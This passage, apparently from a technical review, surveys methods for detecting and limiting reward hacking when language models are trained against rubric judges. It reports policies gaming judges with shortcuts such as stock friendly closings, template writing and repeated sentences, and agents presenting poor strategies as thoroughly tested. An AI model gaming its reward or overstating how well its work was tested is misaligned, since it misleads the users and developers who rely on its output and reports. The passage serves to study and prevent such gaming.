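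Greenblatt's explanation predicts this pattern, because training can reward real success most accurately where success is easy to verify. But the ability explanation predicts it too, if strategy is harder for these models than programming. METR's finding is about how well agents performed, but apparent-success-seeking also depends on how they described their performance. An agent that hands over a poor strategy but points out its weak assumptions has fallen short in ability. If it presents the same strategy as thoroughly tested, the user may act on it.

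## Methods for making rubrics harder to game

Developers who cannot trust a rubric score can look for signs that training has stopped helping, revise the rubric as the policy changes, change what earns points, or wait for events to show which answers were good. They can combine any of these with a more accurate training judge.

### A warning signal that needs no judge

The training judge's score can keep rising after quality has peaked, and running a reference panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how much the policy's answers without the rubric still differ from its answers with the rubric.

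During training, the policy sees only the question. To calculate the gap at a checkpoint, the researchers:

1. add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions;
2. calculate the probability the policy gives to each answer with the rubric in its instructions;
3. calculate the probability it gives to the same answers without the rubric;
4. average the difference over all 3,000 answers.

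gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. Suppose the log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) averages −0.90 without the rubric and −0.70 with it. The gap is −0.20, so showing the rubric makes each token about 22% more likely (e^0.2 = 1.22). If the averages later become −0.75 and −0.70, the gap is −0.05, and the policy gives nearly the same answers whether or not it sees the rubric.

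Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then levelled off or widened, while under the strong judge it narrowed until the end. In every run the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the checkpoint the panel scored highest, so a developer could stop training when the gap stops narrowing.

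The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate. The match between the peaks is better evidence, but 100 steps is a wide margin, because the HealthBench score rose by 3.8 points between steps 100 and 200 in the medical run with the weak judge.

The gap also cannot reveal faults in the rubric, because it compares the policy's output with what the same policy writes when following that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

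### An agent that reads training logs

A stalled gap does not tell a developer what the policy has learned instead. Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in a judge in the CHERRL experiments, built an agent to find this out from the training logs. The logs contain the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but not the separate clean score or bonus. The agent works in stages:

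1. It compares early answers with late ones and proposes a shortcut that may have spread, such as ending with "feel free".
2. It writes code to count how often the shortcut appears at different steps.
3. It narrows the range of steps in which the shortcut took off.
4. It checks high-scoring answers and raises no alarm if the evidence doesn't hold up.

The best version detected the hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. The run with the three-part layout, where the starting point was uncertain, accounts for 82 of those steps. The average error in the other five runs was under eight steps. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, also detected all six cases, but its errors totaled 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, probably because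 a single friendly closing looks harmless unless the reader can see how common such closings have become.

Because the researchers planted the biases, these results do not depend on a judge's opinion of quality. But the planted biases were probably easier to spot than those of an ordinary judge. The comparison also includes only runs with hacking, so it does not show how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent does not repair anything, but Wang and colleagues suggest using the patterns it finds to improve the reward.

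### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

In 2025, two teams wrote new criteria during training to cover habits the original rubric had missed. MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues derived theirs from comparisons between pairs of answers. Rulin Shao and colleagues used a similar method, which they called Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER), to train DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports.

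*RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) adapts RLER to writing video scripts. Each time a prompt comes up, a language model reads the policy's eight answers and writes one to five new criteria. The judge scores the answers on the original rubric and the new criteria together. The program then discards any new criterion on which all eight answers scored the same, and keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those that separated the answers most.

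This version of RLER scored 70.4 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for a fixed rubric for each prompt. Another team also found that RLER did slightly worse than fixed rubrics, on writing and role-play. Both teams were comparing RLER with their own methods on tasks it was not designed for, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works for research reports.

Tian and colleagues' method keeps a criterion unchanged as long as it distinguishes between the eight answers being scored. When all eight get full marks on a criterion, it no longer affects training. A language model may then replace up to three such criteria with new ones based on differences it finds among the answers, and the judge rescores the same answers before the policy learns from them.

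In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story included everything the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its supernatural events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which explained none of the strange events.

The researchers compared replacement criteria that reward a desired quality with ones that penalise a flaw seen in the answers. The untrained model scored 63.7, and training with the fixed rubric raised this to 72.0. Training with new criteria for desired qualities raised it to 74.0, and with new criteria for flaws to 75.8. These scores are averages over four training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation than in most of the experiments described so far. The result also suggests a way around the shortage of criteria for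 flaws, which are easier to write once the policy has produced flawed answers.

The method can replace a criterion only when it no longer distinguishes between the answers. For example, a judge might wrongly pass vague sentences about a drug interaction. If all eight answers get full marks as a result, the criterion can be replaced. If six pass and two fail, the criterion stays, and the policy keeps learning from the judge's error.

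### One revision in EvoRS

Changing the criteria may not be enough, because how a judge turns them into points also matters. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 20 pieces of writing that contained faults such as invented statistics or sources. The pieces averaged 0.96 out of 1 on a checklist, 0.71 on a general quality mark, and 0.42 under a method that starts from full marks and deducts points for flaws.

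EvoRS therefore treats the whole scoring system as something to revise, including the criteria, the type of scoring and the way the parts combine. One revision, at step 25 of a writing run, went as follows:

1. The policy had been writing four answers to each of 32 prompts per step. A judge scored them on six general criteria, including specificity, originality and control of prose.
2. GPT-5.4, acting as the designer of the scoring system, examined recent answers and their scores. It found that the scores hardly separated answers to the same prompt and that some of the writing resembled a filled-in template.
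3. The designer drafted several alternative revisions. One of them tightened three of the six criteria so that answers would lose marks for placeholders, precise but unsupported details, visible word counts and jarring changes of style or language.
4. The program scored the same 48 recent answers with the old and new systems. This revision increased the standard deviation of the scores from 0.067 to 0.073 and their range from 0.267 to 0.292.
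5. The revision also ran without errors and caused no new serious problems in the automatic checks, so it replaced the old system. If no draft had improved on the old system, the old one would have stayed.
6. The program recorded the outcome for the designer to use in later revisions, which it considers every five steps.

The checks in steps 4 and 5 can reject a revision that breaks the scoring. However, a wider spread does not make the scores more accurate, because a criterion that rewarded an irrelevant habit would also spread them.

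Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several reward systems. Three models from different companies graded the results out of 100, and another model checked for hacking patterns that the team had defined in advance and kept hidden from the designer. The hacking rate is the share of answers with such a pattern for writing, and a rate per conversation turn for role-play.

| Reward system | Writing score | Role-play score | Hacking in writing | Hacking in role-play |
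|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| RLER | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| EvoRS, revising criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| EvoRS's final system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |

In role-play, EvoRS beat the fixed rubrics in 145 of 194 conversations. In writing, it won 502 comparisons and lost 463, a very small advantage.

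In the last three rows, revising only the criteria lost most of the gain in role-play. Starting with EvoRS's final scoring system lost even more, perhaps because that system targeted the faults of a policy late in training. If so, developers cannot simply copy a finished scoring system from one training run to the next.

Other versions left out part of the revision process. The role-play score fell by 3.2 points when the program did not compare alternative drafts, by 3.3 when the designer had no record of past revisions, and by 1.8 when the program could not reject a revision. None of these changes lowered the writing score by more than 0.2 points. Each training step took about 21% longer with the full method than with fixed rubrics for each prompt.

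### Taking points away for false claims

Developers can also add criteria about faults to a rubric before training. Two such criteria stopped Llama 4 Maverick from annotating its own jokes, but two general criteria about unnecessary or incorrect content barely helped Ryu and colleagues' medical policy. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried building the penalty into every criterion. Their judge awards +1 if the answer's content on a criterion is correct, 0 if it is missing and −1 if it is wrong.

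The three-way score works like the 1-point penalty in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, so guessing raises the expected score only when the policy is more than 50% confident. It still rewards a policy for stating a dose that has a 40% chance of being wrong, which few doctors would accept.

Zhu and colleagues also changed how they chose the criteria. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt. A fourth model removed faulty criteria and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers kept only the groups that included at least one proposal from each of the three models. Each rubric has up to ten of these criteria, plus general ones for factual correctness and appropriateness.

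Keeping only the criteria that three models all propose filters out one model's mistakes if the models err independently. If each has a 10% chance of proposing the same false criterion, all three will do so only once in 1,000 cases. If they learned the mistake from the same textbook, the rate could be close to 10%. Requiring agreement also removes unusual insights. If each model independently has a 50% chance of proposing a valuable criterion, that criterion survives only one time in eight.

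Another change applies when all eight answers to a prompt get the same reward. A judge then compares the answers in pairs, and the policy learns from a comparison only if the judge picks the same winner whichever answer it sees first.

The next table shows scores as the team added these changes. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1. The third column is the average score on the team's five other medical tests, which have answer keys. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model follows precise instructions.

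| Training reward | HealthBench-Hard | Five medical tests with answer keys | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from one model | 23.6–26.0 | 52.2–54.0 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Criteria from all three models | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| With −1 for wrong content | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| With comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 54.3 | 74.7 |

Nearly all of the medical improvement came on HealthBench-Hard, the one medical test scored with rubrics. The policy may give better advice in ways that multiple-choice tests don't measure, but its scores on those tests don't show that it learned much medicine. The penalty for wrong content is the best-supported change because it raised scores on both kinds of medical test.

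The IFEval results are harder to explain. Scores were more than 35 points lower with criteria from all three models than with criteria from one, and they recovered by 30 points when comparisons were added for ties. Yet those comparisons affected only 90 of about 15,500 groups of answers. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, so differences between runs could account for much of both changes.

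### Paying for the process only when the result is right

Another way to make points harder to earn is to credit a good method only if it leads to the right result. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward to train a judge rather than a policy. The judge reads two long answers, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. If the choice is right, it earns 1 point, plus up to 0.5 for using the appropriate search tool.

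| What the judge does | Search credit always paid | Search credit paid only for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Searches well, chooses correctly | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't search, chooses correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Searches well, chooses wrongly | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't search, chooses wrongly | 0 | 0 |

The judge learned to search excessively when it always received the search credit, and it avoided searching and made more mistakes when it never did. Giving the credit only for correct choices prevented both problems. This condition matters most on hard cases, where every attempt in a group may be wrong. The conditional credit would then have no effect on training, but an unconditional one would teach the judge to search whether or not searching helped.

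On the team's own tests, the judge trained with search tools chose correctly in 91.3% of cases, compared with 68.0% for a judge trained on the same data without them. But these tests closely resemble the training data. In both, the same model wrote the better answer with a source document and the worse answer without it, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise writing based on a document. On two established tests, the judge with search tools scored 79.4% and 77.7%.

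The method works only when the right choice is known. Hu and colleagues knew it because they made the pairs themselves. A developer training a model to solve mathematics problems could use an answer key in the same way, giving credit for sound steps only when the final answer is right. But the method can't be used to grade an essay on free will, because there is no known correct conclusion to check it against.

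### Waiting for outcomes

Some answers only become easy to check later. If a memo predicts that text reminders will cut a clinic's missed appointments by a quarter within six months, a developer can check that prediction against the appointment records once the six months have passed. To do this, the developer needs the model to state each prediction with a probability and a date, and has to keep the memo until that date.

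A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecast affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore raises the average penalty. But a model that chooses its own questions can lower its penalty by predicting near-certainties, such as the clinic still being open next month. Someone else should choose the questions and compare models' forecasts only on the same ones.

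Outcomes are a slow and noisy guide to quality. A sound plan can fail through bad luck, and if a clinic follows the plan, nobody learns what the alternative would have achieved. It takes about 350 resolved predictions from each of two models to reliably distinguish one that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. By the time those predictions resolve, the developer will probably be training a different version of the model.

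The developer can still use late results to test the judge. If the predictions in memos with high rubric scores were no more accurate than those in memos with low scores, the developer would know that the rubric was rewarding something other than accurate prediction. User complaints and follow-up questions arrive sooner, but they reveal only the faults that users notice.

Waiting does not help with conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will, because no later event will settle them. People may still dispute the merits of a plan for AI safety research years later. Even a memo with testable predictions can contain such a question. Accounts can show whether closing a rural clinic saved money, but not whether the saving justified longer journeys for patients.

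Training a model on questions that eventually get a definite answer might teach it to report its confidence honestly, and the habit might carry over to questions that never get one. Without answers to check against, nobody could directly confirm that it had carried over.

### Who checked the improvements

Most of these gains depend on language models' judgments, so errors that the models share would go unnoticed. People checked some part of each experiment, but rarely the quality of the answers.

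| Method | Who scored the main result | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-internalisation gap, Mahmoud and colleagues | Three models | Verdicts on single criteria, using other models' answers |
| Log-reading agent, Wang and colleagues | Comparison with the planted bias | Whether the shortcut was visible around the estimated start |
| Replacing criteria, Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 60 pairs of complete scripts |
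| Revising the scoring system, Li and colleagues | Three models | Hacking labels on 60 outputs |
| Consensus criteria, Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and answer keys | Criteria for 17 questions |
| Conditional search credit, Hu and colleagues | Labels built into the data | 150 of the judge's verdicts |

Only Tian and colleagues had people compare complete answers from the trained policies. This comparison was especially important because GPT-5.4 wrote and revised the rubrics and also graded the final scripts. Five doctoral students in computer science compared pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the script from flaw-based training in 38 cases and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with nine ties or unresolved cases. This supports the main result, though professional scriptwriters might judge differently.

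Zhu and colleagues had two medical experts rate rubric criteria instead of answers. Both rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the criteria from a single model. This supports the team's method for building rubrics but doesn't show that patients would get better advice.

Simple counts can supplement judges. Li and colleagues counted repeated sentences in the role-play conversations. Repeats made up 7.0% of sentences from the untrained model, 15.8% after training on fixed rubrics, 23.1% after RLER and 1.1% after EvoRS. A preference shared by the judges could not have produced these figures, and anyone can check them, but they don't measure whether a story is good.

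### A plan for one task

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Pharmacists or doctors write the initial rubrics. The judge marks the content for each criterion as correct, missing or wrong, and penalizes a wrong dose more than a wrong detail about packaging. A language model may revise the criteria during training, but it is not used in evaluation.

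The developer divides the questions into 5,000 for training, 300 for monitoring and 200 for a final test that nobody opens until training ends. One model is the training judge. Two models from other companies monitor progress, and neither wrote any of the criteria.

Every 25 steps, the developer records the training score, the self-internalisation gap, the average answer length and the share of repeated sentences. The monitoring judges then compare the policy's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric or knowing which is which. They judge each pair in both orders and with two differently worded prompts, since Ryu and colleagues found that changing the prompt's wording alone could reverse a result.

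Every 100 steps, two doctors each compare the same 100 randomly chosen pairs, also without a rubric, and note any claim that could harm a patient. At five minutes per pair, each check takes about 17 hours of the doctors' combined time. When the doctors disagree, the developer keeps both verdicts and counts the pair as half a win.

The developer sets the stopping rule before training begins:

- Stop if the doctors' preference for the policy falls at two checks in a row.
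- Stop if harmful claims appear in more than twice as many of the policy's answers as of the untrained model's.
- Pause and read the logs if the gap has not narrowed for 100 steps, or if the monitoring judges' preference falls while the training score rises.
- After stopping, keep the version that the doctors preferred most often, excluding any that broke the limit on harmful claims.

In this invented example, the untrained model makes a harmful claim in four of its 100 answers.

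| Step | Training score | Gap | Monitoring judges prefer the policy | Doctors prefer the policy | Answers with a harmful claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 58% | 57% | 4 |
| 200 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 63% | 62% | 4 |
| 300 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 60% | 54% | 7 |
| 400 | 0.73 | −0.08 | 57% | 45% | 11 |

At step 300 the training score has risen but the monitoring judges' preference has fallen, so the developer pauses to read the logs. The doctors' preference has also fallen, from 62% to 54%, but with 100 pairs that could easily be chance, so the rule requires two falls. By step 400 the doctors' preference has fallen again and the number of harmful claims has passed the limit of eight, so the developer stops and keeps the version from step 200. If the developer had used the training score alone, or waited for the monitoring judges to prefer the untrained model, they would have chosen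 the version from step 400.

Choosing the best of several checkpoints favours lucky results, so the 62% is probably a little too high. For the final test, doctors who took no part in the earlier checks compare the chosen checkpoint with the untrained model on the 200 unopened questions. If the two were equally good, the checkpoint would be unlikely to score 115 or more out of 200.

Rare dangers require a separate search because a random sample can miss them. If one answer in 100 contains a particular harmful claim, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The doctors should also read answers that the training judge scored highly and the monitoring judges scored poorly, because undeserved credit is most likely there. The developer should leave those answers out of the win rate, since they are not a fair sample of what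 patients would receive.
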